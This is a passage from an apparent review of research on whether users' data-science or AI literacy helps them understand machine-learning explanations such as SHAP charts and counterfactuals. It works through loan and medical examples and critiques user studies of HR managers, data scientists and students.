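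Naqvi and colleagues discarded the first round and recruited again through university newsletters, professional groups and personal contacts. They received 290 responses, of which 108 qualified. The final sample was 12 experts, who scored at least 67% on the test, and 11 novices, who scored between 33% and 66%. The researchers also asked everyone about their experience and usual way of working, and in rare cases moved someone to the other group before the task began.

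Naqvi and colleagues chose the cutoffs both to reflect differences in performance and to produce groups of similar size, so "expert" here means someone in the upper part of this pool. The test is too imprecise to place people near a cutoff with confidence. With a reliability of 0.74, the standard error of one person's score is about half a standard deviation (√(1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.51). A person of average knowledge could easily score anywhere from the 16th to the 84th percentile. Hornberger and colleagues also offer a ten-question version that takes less than five minutes, but its reliability is only 0.61, and they advise using it only to compare groups.

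### How poor measurement can hide or create an effect

Suppose explanations raise literate users' accuracy by six points and don't help anyone else, so the true interaction is six points. A researcher uses a test to form two groups of equal size, but 20% of the people in each belong in the other. The group labeled literate gains 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 points and the other gains 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, so the measured interaction is only 3.6 points. With the 11-point standard deviation used earlier, the researcher would need about 1,170 participants instead of 420 for an 80% chance of detecting the interaction.

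The errors also make literacy seem unnecessary. Literacy is necessary in this example, yet the low-scoring group appears to benefit by 1.2 points. In a large study, that gain could be statistically significant, and researchers could wrongly conclude that people without literacy benefit from explanations. Cheating on the test distorts the result more. If only 30 of 100 high scorers are literate and the rest used a chatbot, the high scorers gain just 1.8 points on average, and literacy seems to do little even though the whole gain comes from the literate users.

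Random errors like these usually make a real effect look smaller. Self-ratings can also make an effect appear where none exists, because they partly reflect how people feel about AI. In the study by Koch and colleagues, AI literacy scores on MAILS correlated at 0.55 with positive attitudes towards AI, much more strongly than with test scores in their other sample. AI enthusiasts may rate their own literacy highly and also find any explanation persuasive.

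An explanation may persuade enthusiasts, as it did the doctor in the earlier example, while sceptics ignore it and nobody understands it. If the model is accurate enough, people with high self-ratings will then appear to benefit more. With a less accurate model, the same behaviour lowers the enthusiasts' accuracy, and self-rated literacy will appear to make explanations harmful. Studies would expose the problem in both cases by reporting separately how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

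Overconfidence may also matter in its own right, since people who are sure they understand a model have less reason to check it. Subtracting each person's test score from their self-rating is a misleading way to measure overconfidence, because the result depends heavily on the test score. If both scores have the same spread and correlate at 0.055, as in Verí's pooled estimate, the difference correlates with the test score at −0.69. Low scorers will look overconfident and high scorers modest, even if the self-ratings contain almost no information. A finding that "overconfident" users gain little from explanations could then mean only that users with low test scores gain little.

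*Conditional Endorsement* (2026), an analysis of survey data on Canadian adults' skills, avoids difference scores for this reason. The survey asks people to judge how well they did on a skills test they have just taken, so the self-rating and the score at least refer to the same performance. It doesn't ask about AI, so the analysis treats overconfidence about the test only as a proxy for the risk of trusting AI too much. A study of AI explanations could ask for the same judgement after a data-science test and then compare people with equal scores but different self-ratings.

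## The skills needed to read an explanation and act on it

Whether users need data-science literacy depends on what they have to do with an explanation. Reading it requires working out what it shows about the model, while acting on it also requires judging the case itself to decide whether to follow the model's advice.

### A worked feature attribution

Suppose a bank's model predicts the risk that a loan applicant will default, meaning fail to repay. For one applicant it predicts 0.47, and the loan officer sees this explanation:

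| Part of the explanation | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Average prediction for all applicants | 0.20 |
| Debt ratio (debt payments as a share of income) | +0.15 |
| Missed payments | +0.10 |
| Postcode | +0.06 |
| Income | −0.04 |
| Prediction for this applicant | 0.47 |

In general, such an explanation has the form

f(x) = φ₀ + Σφᵢ

where f(x) is the prediction for applicant x, φ₀ is the baseline (here the average prediction) and φᵢ is the contribution of input i. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and proved that only one set of contributions of this form has three properties they wanted. One is that the contributions add up exactly to the prediction. Another is that an input's contribution never falls when the model changes to depend on that input more.

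SHAP finds the contributions by adding the inputs one at a time. Suppose the average prediction is 0.20 for all applicants, 0.30 for those with this debt ratio, 0.25 for those with these missed payments and 0.45 for those with both. If SHAP adds the debt ratio before the missed payments, the debt ratio contributes 0.10 and the missed payments contribute 0.15. In the opposite order, the missed payments contribute 0.05 and the debt ratio contributes 0.20. SHAP averages over all orders, which gives 0.15 for the debt ratio and 0.10 for the missed payments. In this example, postcode and income contribute the same amount in every order.

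To read the chart, the officer only has to compare and add numbers. Compared with the average applicant, this applicant's debt ratio raised the prediction most, and the income lowered it slightly. Recognizing which conclusions the chart doesn't support is harder. The officer might subtract the 0.10 shown for missed payments and conclude that the model would have predicted 0.37 without that information. But once the debt ratio is known, the information on missed payments raises the average prediction from 0.30 to 0.45, so the prediction without it would be 0.32. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), even published researchers have misread such contributions by considering only some of the ways inputs combine.

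### What a feature attribution does not show

A feature attribution does not show causes. Suppose the model also has an input recording whether the applicant's bank recently had a payment outage. Outages cause missed payments, and so does financial trouble. When an applicant has missed payments, an outage makes financial trouble a less likely reason, so the model predicts a lower risk. The chart then shows a negative number for the outage, although outages don't make anyone better able to repay. *cc-Shapley* (2026) analyses this pattern and argues that Shapley values, the averages that SHAP uses, have no unambiguous interpretation without causal knowledge. A reader can learn from statistics that association does not imply causation, but needs domain knowledge to understand why people miss payments.

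The chart also doesn't show what would happen if an input changed. Suppose the model predicts a higher risk for people with zero or ten credit cards than for people with two. The chart might show +0.05 for credit cards in both high-risk cases. The person with none could lower the prediction by getting a card, but the person with ten would need to give some up.

People often draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without formal training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. Participants generally read correctly which inputs mattered most and whether each raised or lowered the score. But four of the nine also used the chart to infer what would happen if an input increased, and three used it to decide what the applicant should change.

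Xuan and colleagues then ran an online experiment in which 54 people saw a feature attribution chart with only a brief note on what it showed. They answered 67.6% of the questions correctly when the chart contained the answer. When it didn't, they chose "cannot tell from this explanation" only 28.7% of the time. Some may have avoided that option because it felt like giving up, but the interviews suggest that many people believe the chart contains the answer.

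Finally, the chart doesn't show whether the prediction is right. The contributions add up to 0.47 whether or not the applicant later repays. Even if the model's probabilities are accurate, about 53 of every 100 applicants with this prediction will repay.

### Baselines, correlated inputs and averages

Each contribution is relative to the baseline. Suppose every extra $1,000 of income lowers the predicted risk by 0.004, whatever the other inputs are. The applicant earns $50,000 and the average applicant earns $40,000, so income contributes −0.004 × 10 = −0.04. If the bank instead compared the applicant with its existing borrowers, who earn $60,000 on average, income would contribute +0.04. Both numbers are correct, so the officer has to know which group the chart uses as its baseline.

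Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe research showing that changing the baseline can reverse the sign of most contributions for the same model and case. They regard this as a fault only when researchers don't state the baseline or present one set of contributions as the only correct set. The choice of method matters too. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median correlation between two methods' rankings of the inputs was below 0.5.

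Correlated inputs create another ambiguity. Suppose a simpler model uses income and ignores postcode. Half the applicants have low incomes and live in the north, and the model predicts a risk of 0.30 for them. The other half have high incomes and live in the south, and the model predicts 0.10 for them. The average prediction is 0.20, so the chart for a northern applicant has to account for an extra 0.10.

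One version of SHAP fills in missing inputs with values from randomly chosen applicants. Changing the postcode never changes the prediction, so income gets +0.10 and postcode gets zero. This version has the drawback of testing the model on combinations that may not exist, such as low-income southerners. Another version averages over applicants who share the known values. Living in the north is then as informative as having a low income, so each gets +0.05. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP the second way but offer the first as an approximation for independent inputs. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two agree only when the inputs are independent. In the bank's chart, postcode's +0.06 could therefore mean that the model uses postcode or something correlated with it.

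The officer may also see a chart that ranks the inputs by their importance to the model as a whole. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) describes how common software produces such a chart by averaging the size of each input's contributions, ignoring their signs, over all the training cases. Suppose a past bankruptcy adds 0.294 to the prediction for the 2% of applicants who have had one, and its absence subtracts 0.006 for everyone else. The average size is only about 0.012. An input that moves every prediction by 0.02 would rank higher, although bankruptcy may be decisive for the few applicants who have had one.

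All ten machine-learning developers whom Okeson and colleagues interviewed in a preliminary study used rankings of features by average importance somewhere in their work. Using such a ranking to explain the result for one applicant is an example of the ecological fallacy, which means drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages. The opposite mistake is to treat a chart that explains one applicant's result as a description of the whole model.

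### Other kinds of explanation

Other explanations demand different inferences. The table lists what each kind requires and the misreading it invites.

| Explanation | What the user must infer | Data-science knowledge | Domain knowledge | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How far each input moved this prediction from the baseline | Baselines, correlation, causation | Whether the input is a sensible reason | "Changing this input would change the prediction by this much" |
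| Saliency map | What the model responded to in the marked region | How models pick up accidental patterns | What the region contains | "The model saw what an expert would see there" |
| Similar examples | Whether the cases are alike in ways that matter | How the system chose them and how little a few cases prove | Which similarities matter | "These cases are typical" |
| Counterfactual | That a certain change would alter the model's output | The difference between the output and the real outcome | Whether the change is possible | "The inputs named are the most important ones" |
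| Written reasons | Which inputs counted, in which direction and how much | How the system produced the text | Whether the reasons are good | "This is how the model reached its answer" |

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) divides reading an image explanation into two steps. The user first recognises what is in the marked region and then reasons about it. On a chest X-ray, the region might contain both a white shadow and the wire of a heart monitor. A radiologist can identify both, but the map doesn't show which one influenced the model. It may have been the wire, since sicker patients wear monitors, as with the printed label in the earlier example. A map that matches an expert's own markings is therefore weak evidence that the model used the right reason. Some methods produce much the same map after researchers replace the model's learned weights with random numbers.

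Judging how much similar examples prove is hard, even though they look like the easiest explanation for doctors and loan officers, who compare cases all the time. Suppose a system predicts pneumonia, and 60 of the 100 earlier patients most like the current one had it. If the system picked three of those 100 at random, all three would have had pneumonia about one time in five. If it picked only patients whose diagnosis matched its prediction, all three would have had it every time. A doctor who doesn't know how the system chose its examples can't tell whether three matching cases are strong evidence or none at all.

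For the loan applicant, a counterfactual might be that the model would have predicted a risk below the bank's limit if the debt ratio had been 30% instead of 45%. This describes only the model's output. If the applicant paid off debts with an unrecorded loan from a relative, the predicted risk would fall, but the applicant would still owe the money. The counterfactual also doesn't show that the debt ratio was the most important input, because a small change to a less important input may be enough to cross the limit. Seven of the nine people in the credit-limit interviews mistakenly took the input in a counterfactual to be the most important one.

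Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, found the same confusion in a larger group. They showed 200 people explanations of predicted disease risk and asked whether statements were true, false or impossible to infer. Four in five participants reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. For counterfactuals, 53% correctly judged a statement that could be inferred from the explanation, and 39% recognised that a statement about the importance of the inputs could not be. For a chart of each input's overall importance, 68% were right about what the chart showed, but significantly fewer than 39% recognised what could not be inferred from it. People who read too much into this chart were also more confident than those who saw its limits, which suggests that people can misread an explanation they find easy to read without realising it. The questions differed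 between explanations, so some of the contrast may reflect how hard they were.

Written reasons require the least statistical skill, since a sentence such as "The risk is high because debts are large and the applicant missed two payments" involves no chart reading. But it leaves out how much each reason counted, and a language model may have written it as a plausible justification without access to the risk calculation. The loan officer can judge from experience whether these are good reasons for refusing a loan, but needs to know how the system generated the sentence to judge whether the risk model used them.

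### How people use explanations to predict a model's output

Researchers at the National University of Singapore ran two studies of how people use an explanation to reach an answer. They first listened to students thinking aloud, then built computer models of the students' reasoning and compared the models with the answers of larger groups online. The main task in both studies was forward simulation, which means predicting what the AI will output for a given case.

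In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) used three datasets, on personal income, forest types and wine quality. Each case had five inputs and two possible labels, such as "Type 1" and "Type 2" wine. Some participants saw a signed feature attribution, whose bars pointed towards one label or the other. Others saw an unsigned version, whose bars showed how strongly each input supported the AI's answer but not which answer that was. A third group saw no explanation.

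Twenty undergraduates thought aloud while doing the task, and the researchers identified four strategies:

- **Sensitive-features categorization:** focusing on the same few inputs in every case and ignoring the explanation.
- **Salient-features categorization:** finding the inputs with the largest bars and recalling earlier cases with similar values.
- **Attribution sum:** adding up the influences towards each label and choosing the stronger side.
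- **Importance categorization:** looking for patterns in the bars alone, such as "if vinegar taint matters more than alcohol, it is Type 1". This ignores the actual values of the inputs.

Everyone who saw signed bars used the attribution sum. People who saw unsigned bars had to work out the direction of each influence from earlier cases, and they did this in different ways.

The online study had 335 participants, who each practised on ten cases per session before the test. The table shows how often they predicted the AI's output correctly; guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

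| Dataset | No explanation | Unsigned bars | Signed bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 68.4% | 80.1% | 85.8% |
| Forest type | 58.0% | 61.7% | 94.7% |
| Wine quality | 61.3% | 65.4% | 83.8% |

Participants did significantly better with signed bars than with no explanation on all three datasets, while unsigned bars helped significantly only on income. This is some evidence that people don't need data-science knowledge to extract information from explanations, since the study had no educational requirements and participants could predict most outputs by adding bars. However, the researchers had excluded another 165 people who failed a test on reading the interface, so the results don't represent all users. The benefit also depended largely on having the bars in view. When people who had practised with signed bars took the test without them, they were not significantly more accurate than people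 who had never seen an explanation.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted their cognitive model, CoAX, to each online participant's answers to find out which strategy that person used. A simulated user in CoAX stores earlier cases, recalls those that are similar and recent, and applies one of the four strategies. The researchers inferred that each person used the strategy that best reproduced their answers. Random guessing was the best fit for about 14% of participants, and the researchers left them out of the comparison of strategies.

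With unsigned bars, 37–39% of participants fitted the strategy of summing attributions, 22–35% fitted ignoring the explanation and 18–37% fitted recalling similar cases. Only 3–7% fitted the flawed strategy of reading the bars alone. Summing attributions worked best on all three datasets, and significantly better than ignoring the explanation. Its advantage over recalling similar cases was significant only for wine. These results depend on how well CoAX describes people. It fitted participants' answers more closely than standard machine-learning models did, but for signed bars a small neural network scored better on a measure that penalises complexity.

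The second study, *Rules or Weights?*, compared two explanations of a whole model. One was a list of weights, which users multiply by a case's values and add up. The other was a decision tree, a series of rules such as "if alcohol is above 11%, check vinegar taint next". A third group saw a mixture of the two. The researchers first had 24 students think aloud. Then 340 people online completed 40 forward-simulation trials about either wine or mushrooms, followed by 40 trials of a harder task, in which they had to change one input so that the AI would give the other output. The researchers had excluded another 300 people, nearly half of those tested, for failing the comprehension questions.

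Neither explanation was better overall. With the explanation in view, people predicted the AI's output for mushrooms correctly 78.7% of the time using rules and 65.6% using weights. For wine, weights were easier to remember. Without the explanation in view, people who had learned weights scored 72.3% and those who had learned rules scored 63.9%. Changing the output was much harder than predicting it. On wine, people succeeded in 43.6% of trials with weights and 26.8% with rules. This fits the finding from the credit-limit interviews that people can read an explanation correctly without knowing what a change would do.

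Bin Rawshan and colleagues identified seven strategies and built them into a second cognitive model, CoXAM. The accuracy figures below come from its simulated users.

| Task | Strategy | What the user does | Result in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | Approximate calculation | Multiplies weights by values and adds roughly | 48.1% for wine, 62.7% for mushrooms |
| Predict the output | Feature attribution | Judges by eye which inputs are high and which way they push | 73.3% for wine, 52.8% for mushrooms |
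| Predict the output | Tree traversal | Follows the rules branch by branch | Faster than judging by eye, slightly less accurate for wine |
| Change the output | Inverse calculation | Works out the change needed from the weights | 47.3% for wine, 48.9% for mushrooms |
| Change the output | Inverse feature attribution | Estimates the change needed by eye | 50.3% for wine, 44.9% for mushrooms |
| Change the output | Threshold crossing | Moves an input past a cutoff in the tree | Very ineffective for wine |
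| Change the output | Availability heuristic | Repeats a change from an earlier case | Least accurate for both |

Explicit calculation did badly on wine because the numbers were larger and harder to add mentally. CoXAM assumes that people also care about time. A simulated user picks the strategy with the highest value of

V = U − γT

where U is the probability of being right, T is the expected time in seconds and γ is the cost the user puts on each second. Judging wine by eye took the simulated user 11.1 seconds and following the tree took 9.1. If judging by eye were one percentage point more accurate, it would be worth the extra two seconds only to a user with γ below 0.005. This may be why poor strategies survive. According to CoXAM, people with rules simply repeated an earlier change in about 43% of trials, although this worked worst. The model reproduced people's accuracy less well on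 this task (correlation 0.72) than on forward simulation (0.91), so that percentage is uncertain. If it is roughly right, many failures came from saving effort, which more knowledge would not necessarily cure.

### From reading to acting

People can predict a model's output perfectly without any idea of whether it is right. Bin Rawshan and colleagues note that in a joint decision, users need one mental model of how the AI decides and another of the truth. Suppose the loan officer's bank earns $2,000 on a loan that the applicant repays and loses $3,000 on a default. The bank breaks even when the risk of default is 2,000 / (2,000 + 3,000) = 0.40, so the system recommends refusing the applicant, whose predicted risk is 0.47.

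The officer first needs enough domain knowledge to notice that postcode is a doubtful reason. A postcode may reflect local unemployment, which is relevant to repayment, or it may stand in for ethnicity, which many countries forbid lenders to consider. Someone who knew only data science could find the postcode on the chart and see nothing wrong with it.

The officer next has to judge whether postcode changed the result, which requires data-science knowledge. Subtracting postcode's contribution leaves 0.41, which is what the model would predict on average across postcodes. That average is above the limit, but predictions for some postcodes could still be below it. If the software allows it, the officer can run the model again with other postcodes and everything else unchanged. If the predictions ranged from 0.36 to 0.52, the same applicant would have qualified for a loan with some postcodes.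 If the prediction stayed at 0.47 for every postcode, the model would not be using postcode at all, and postcode's number on the chart would come from a correlated input.

Even if postcode did change the result, the applicant may still be a bad risk, so the officer has to weigh the prediction against other evidence. Suppose the officer starts from the predicted risk of 0.41 and has seen a signed contract for a more secure job, which the model doesn't take into account. The officer believes from experience that such contracts are half as common among people who default as among people who repay. The odds of default are 0.41 / 0.59 ≈ 0.69, and halving them gives about 0.35, or a risk of 0.26. The officer needs lending experience to estimate the strength of the evidence and knowledge of probability to combine it with the prediction. The officer must also avoid counting evidence twice. If the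 model already had information about the new job, halving the odds would give it too much weight.

Finally, the officer must decide whether to override the recommendation. At a risk of 0.26, the loan would earn the bank about $700 on average. But an officer who expects blame for a default, and none for refusing a good customer, may follow the model anyway. Others may lack the time or authority to overrule it. More data-science training would not remove these obstacles, and researchers who measured only final decisions could mistake their effects for a failure to understand the explanation.

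Conversely, people can sometimes act on an explanation they don't fully understand. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) reports what experts thought explanations should provide under the EU's data protection law. Two participants thought SHAP charts might mislead people, and others found them confusing or too difficult. But the participants also saw some use in the charts for customers who want to contest a decision, because the charts show where to inquire further. If the loan applicant sees "missed payments" on the chart but has never missed one, they can ask the bank to correct the record. They can do this without understanding baselines or correlation, as long as they know their own payment history.

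## Whether users who know more data science understand explanations better

If understanding an explanation takes data-science knowledge, people with that knowledge should answer more questions about it correctly than people without it. Few researchers have made this comparison, and their results depend on the kind of explanation, the questions they asked and how they decided who was knowledgeable.

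### HR managers and a recruiting dashboard

In the closest test with ordinary professionals, Kalff and Simbeck (2025, *Explained, yet misunderstood*) showed 410 human-resources (HR) managers in Germany a copy of a recruiting dashboard that a software company advertises. The dashboard ranks job applicants and gives each one a letter grade and a "skill match". In the company's original, the top applicant has an A although lower-ranked applicants match the required skills much better, and nothing on the screen explains why.

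All the managers first judged the plain dashboard. Kalff and Simbeck then randomly gave each of them one of three versions with an added explanation:

- **Important features:** the features that influenced the result, without numbers for how much each one counted.
- **Counterfactuals:** a "What if?" box describing what would have led to another result.
- **Model criteria:** the general criteria by which the model ranks all applicants.

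The managers rated how trustworthy, transparent, comprehensible and useful each version was, and whether they could act on it. They also answered yes, no or "you can't tell" to five factual statements about it, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills". Random guessing would get 1.67 of the five right on average.

Kalff and Simbeck measured AI literacy with 15 statements from SNAIL, the self-rating scale described earlier. They grouped managers by these self-ratings, not by tested knowledge, dividing the scale into three equal intervals that put 91 managers in the low group, 185 in the medium and 134 in the high.

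All three explanations improved the ratings, by 0.2 to 0.3 points on average from starting values of about 3. The improvement was statistically significant for every explanation in the medium and high groups and for none in the low group. Kalff and Simbeck conclude that people need some prior knowledge before an explanation improves their view of a dashboard. But ratings in the low group also rose, by 0.2 to 0.3 points, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 in the other two. The low group had only about 30 people per explanation and the medium group about 60, so a gain of the same size was less likely to be significant in the low group. Kalff and Simbeck tested each group separately instead of comparing the gains between groups.

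Scores on the factual statements followed a different pattern. The table gives the average number of right answers, out of five, before and after the explanation appeared. An asterisk marks a change with a p-value below 0.05.

| Explanation | Low literacy | Medium literacy | High literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| Counterfactuals | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
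| Model criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

With important features, managers with high data-science literacy gained 1.37 right answers while those with low literacy lost 0.22, a difference of 1.59 between the groups' changes. With counterfactuals, the difference was 0.83, mostly because the low group got worse. With model criteria, it was 0.12, because scores fell by about half a point at every literacy level. Managers who liked an explanation had often not understood it. The medium group's ratings rose most for the model criteria, by about 0.5 points, although these lowered its score on the facts.

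### How far the HR results support the claim

The gain from 1.98 to 3.35 is the best evidence in the experiment that literate users get more out of an explanation, but the starting score is oddly low. High-literacy managers who would later see counterfactuals or model criteria scored 2.29 and 2.48 on the same plain dashboard. Kalff and Simbeck call the result astonishing and suggest that random variation may have produced the differences between their groups. A group that scores unusually low by chance will usually score higher the next time, whatever it sees. If the three high-literacy groups were about the same size, their average starting score was 2.25. Measured from that average, the gain is 1.10 instead of 1.37, so chance probably explains some of the gain but not most of it.

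The high group also scored lower than the low group on the plain dashboard in all three conditions, averaging 2.25 against 2.79. Kalff and Simbeck attribute this to overconfidence. The plain dashboard showed very little, so "you can't tell" may often have been the right answer, and people who consider themselves knowledgeable may have been reluctant to choose it. If so, their later gain is harder to interpret, because a manager who prefers a definite answer will do better once the dashboard contains enough information to support one, even without reading it more skilfully.

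Changes in scores from one version to the next are hard to interpret on their own, because an added explanation can change the right answer to a statement from "you can't tell" to "yes", which may make it easier or harder. Everyone also saw the plain dashboard first, and no group saw it twice. If boredom alone lowered scores by half a right answer the second time, the model criteria did no harm, and the counterfactuals helped the high-literacy group by about three-quarters of an answer. Comparisons between literacy levels are somewhat safer, as long as boredom and the changes in difficulty affected everybody equally.

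The table also contains nine significance tests, and with that many, one or two may fall below 0.05 by chance. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0056 here. Only the high group's gain from important features and the medium group's loss from model criteria (p = 0.004) fall below that threshold. The low group's loss from counterfactuals (p = 0.031) doesn't, so it is weak evidence that counterfactuals confuse people who know little about AI.

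The experiment supports the claim that users who know more data science understand explanations better, but for only one of the three explanations. It also shows that a badly chosen explanation can leave everyone no better informed, however much they say they know about AI. The managers never chose an applicant, so the experiment can't show whether those who understood the dashboard better would have hired better people.

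### How data scientists used the same kind of tools

Studying professional data scientists can help test whether data-science knowledge is enough to read explanations well. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues examined how data scientists used two popular tools, SHAP and a generalized additive model (GAM). A GAM predicts by adding up separate contributions from each input, so people can plot and inspect each contribution.

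Kaur and colleagues first watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company each explore a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers had built several problems into the task, based on interviews about what goes wrong in practice. For example, they had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data. Filling in missing values with the average is careless but common, and here it made the predicted chance of a high income jump at exactly 38.

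| Problem in the data or the task | Data scientists who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Many high earners have a false age of 38 | 4 |
| A model based on 1994 data may not suit the present | 10 |
| One kind of employer appears under three names | 1 |
| Two inputs both record education, which splits its importance | 3 |
| Working hours are grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |

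Participants noticed only 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, or any wish to test further. The two problems that most participants noticed require general caution about old data and small samples more than close reading of a chart. Participants nevertheless rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the jump at age 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

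Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. They asked what the axes of the charts represented, including the axis for each input's score. For the chart explaining a single prediction, 5.6% described the score accurately and another 16.4% gave a correct but incomplete description. More than half didn't understand the score at all, and many of them thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true answers. For the other two kinds of chart, only 1.9% described the score accurately.

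About half of those surveyed saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important ones appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were not significantly more likely to express suspicion about the data, the model or the tool, or significantly less willing to deploy the model. Across all versions, about two-thirds rated the model as ready.

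These results count heavily against the idea that a background in machine learning is enough to understand explanations. They are weaker evidence on whether it helps, because everyone surveyed had such a background. Within the sample, more experience did seem to help. People who had used machine learning for longer, and those for whom it was a bigger part of their daily work, answered more of the multiple-choice questions about the charts correctly. Those who had used it for longer, and those who read the charts more accurately, also rated the model as less ready. Kaur and colleagues hadn't planned these analyses and label them exploratory.

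More experienced participants did not always spot problems. One participant with two months' experience worried that a jump in the late thirties made no sense as an effect of ageing, while another with four years' experience looked at the tampered charts and reported no red flags.

### Expert and novice data scientists

Six years later, Kaur returned to the question with Naqvi and colleagues, in the study discussed above for its trouble recruiting experts. The dataset held records of Titanic passengers, and the model predicted who survived. Participants had a short tutorial and several kinds of SHAP chart, and they thought aloud as they worked. They could use the charts or any other method to answer the ten questions at the end.

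The 11 novices got 80.9% right on average and the 12 experts 74.2%. Both groups were about equally confident, at roughly 6 out of 7.

Naqvi and colleagues attribute the difference more to working style than to ability. Novices studied the charts one by one, asked what the colours and axes meant, and went back to the charts before answering. They spent 12.1% of the session on the tutorial, while experts spent 8.7%. Experts typically examined one chart of each type and skimmed the others. They used SHAP mainly to check the ideas they already had about the data, and many stopped looking at the charts once they felt they knew enough.

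The novices' approach worked well on these questions because many of the answers were in the charts. It would be risky with a misleading explanation, because novices tended to treat SHAP as the truth. Experts were more sceptical, but often for the wrong reasons. When odd patterns appeared in the charts, several blamed SHAP for faults in the data or the model. Only two experts correctly distinguished SHAP from the source of the fault and saw that the charts had helped to reveal it. Learning about such faults is probably the most useful thing that someone deciding whether to trust a prediction can get from an explanation.

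The sample is too small to show that novices do better than experts. The novices' lead of 6.7 percentage points is two-thirds of one question. Naqvi and colleagues report no significance test, but their averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval from about 8 points in favour of the experts to 21 in favour of the novices, so the data also fit a moderate advantage for experts.

The experts and novices were also more alike than those labels suggest. Naqvi and colleagues say that they rarely overrode the literacy test when assigning people to groups, but their participant list shows that 7 of the 11 novices scored above the novices' limit of 66% and one expert scored 45%. The experts averaged 81% and the novices 70%. All the novices had some training in machine learning, and one worked as a machine-learning researcher. The study compares more and less experienced data scientists, so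 it can't show how a doctor or loan officer with no training would have done. It does suggest that, among people who know the basics, taking time over the charts can matter as much as further expertise.

### Why people with and without AI training trust numbers

Knowledge can also lead people to see more in an explanation than it contains. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 undergraduates taking an AI course with 83 people, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who reported no knowledge of AI or programming. Participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made the same moves but gave different kinds of messages: one gave reasons in full sentences, another only announced its moves (for example, "I will move right"), and the third displayed a row of unlabelled numbers.

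The numbers were Q-values, a program's estimates of how much future reward each available action will bring. The students had already taken exams on reinforcement learning, where Q-values are common. But nobody told participants what the numbers were or which action each belonged to. Someone who guessed correctly could learn which move the robot rated highest, but not why.

Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including how intelligent and how understandable they were. Students found the robot with the numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but ranked it as more intelligent. On every quality except intelligence, people without an AI background preferred the robot that announced its moves. They showed no significant preference on intelligence.

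The written answers suggest that the groups had different reasons. Many students took the numbers as evidence of an algorithm at work and believed they could use them to diagnose faults, though they admitted they didn't know what the numbers meant. Some people without AI training were impressed because the numbers baffled them. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

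A few students worked out that the robot chose the action with the highest number, so their AI course helped them learn something from the numbers. For most, the course seems to have given them a reason to believe that the numbers were informative. A data-literate student would have asked for labels. Completing an AI course is therefore a weak sign of the literacy that explanations require, like the job titles and computer science degrees discussed earlier.

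Ehsan and colleagues measured participants' impressions but did not test their comprehension or ask them to make a decision. They matched the two groups on age and level of education, but university students and online workers may differ in other ways, such as familiarity with technology. The study also used numbers that nobody could fully interpret. The students' training might have given them a real advantage with a properly labelled chart.

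### Numeracy, careful thinking and the feeling of understanding

Basic skill with numbers may matter more than knowledge of machine learning. *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) describes a study in which data scientists and experts in subjects such as botany and conflict studies tried prototype software that builds machine-learning models automatically. Participants took two numeracy tests and the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people check an answer that comes to mind quickly. They also rated their own numeracy and data-science expertise.

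The researchers used factor analysis to group measures that rise and fall together. The two numeracy tests and the reflection test formed one factor, while self-rated data-science expertise and self-rated numeracy belonged to another. People who scored higher on the first factor said they could make better sense of the software's output (t = 2.35). The factor containing self-rated expertise showed no such association. Neither factor predicted whether people felt able to explain how the software had produced its output.

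Only 38 people provided complete data, and a step-by-step procedure chose which variables to keep in the analysis, which tends to make those variables look more reliable than they are. The outcome was self-reported, and nobody checked whether participants had interpreted the output correctly. The researchers also point out that their expertise measure behaved like a measure of confidence, so the study can't show that real expertise is irrelevant. It does give some support to the possibility, raised earlier, that carefulness explains what looks like an effect of literacy.

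A newer survey seems to support the claim directly, but it relies on people's ratings of their own literacy and understanding. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, asked 342 AI users in South Korea to rate one AI system they had used. People who felt that the system explained itself well also tended to feel that they understood it. This association was more than three times as strong among people who rated their AI literacy high (one standard deviation above the mean) as among those who rated it low (one below), with standardized coefficients of 0.54 and 0.16. The interaction was statistically significant.

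The claim predicts this interaction between literacy and explanations, but all the measures are participants' opinions. Rehman didn't vary the explanations, test whether people understood the systems, or record which systems they had in mind, so one person may have been rating a chatbot and another a film recommender. One of the three literacy items asked about confidence in using AI tools, so, as with other self-ratings, enthusiasm for AI could produce the interaction by itself. Rehman notes that users may overestimate their understanding.

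In Kalff and Simbeck's HR experiment, as in the survey, managers' opinions of the explanations improved most clearly among those with medium or high self-rated literacy. From these ratings alone, researchers would have concluded that literate users benefited from all three explanations, but those same managers got fewer facts right when they were shown model criteria.

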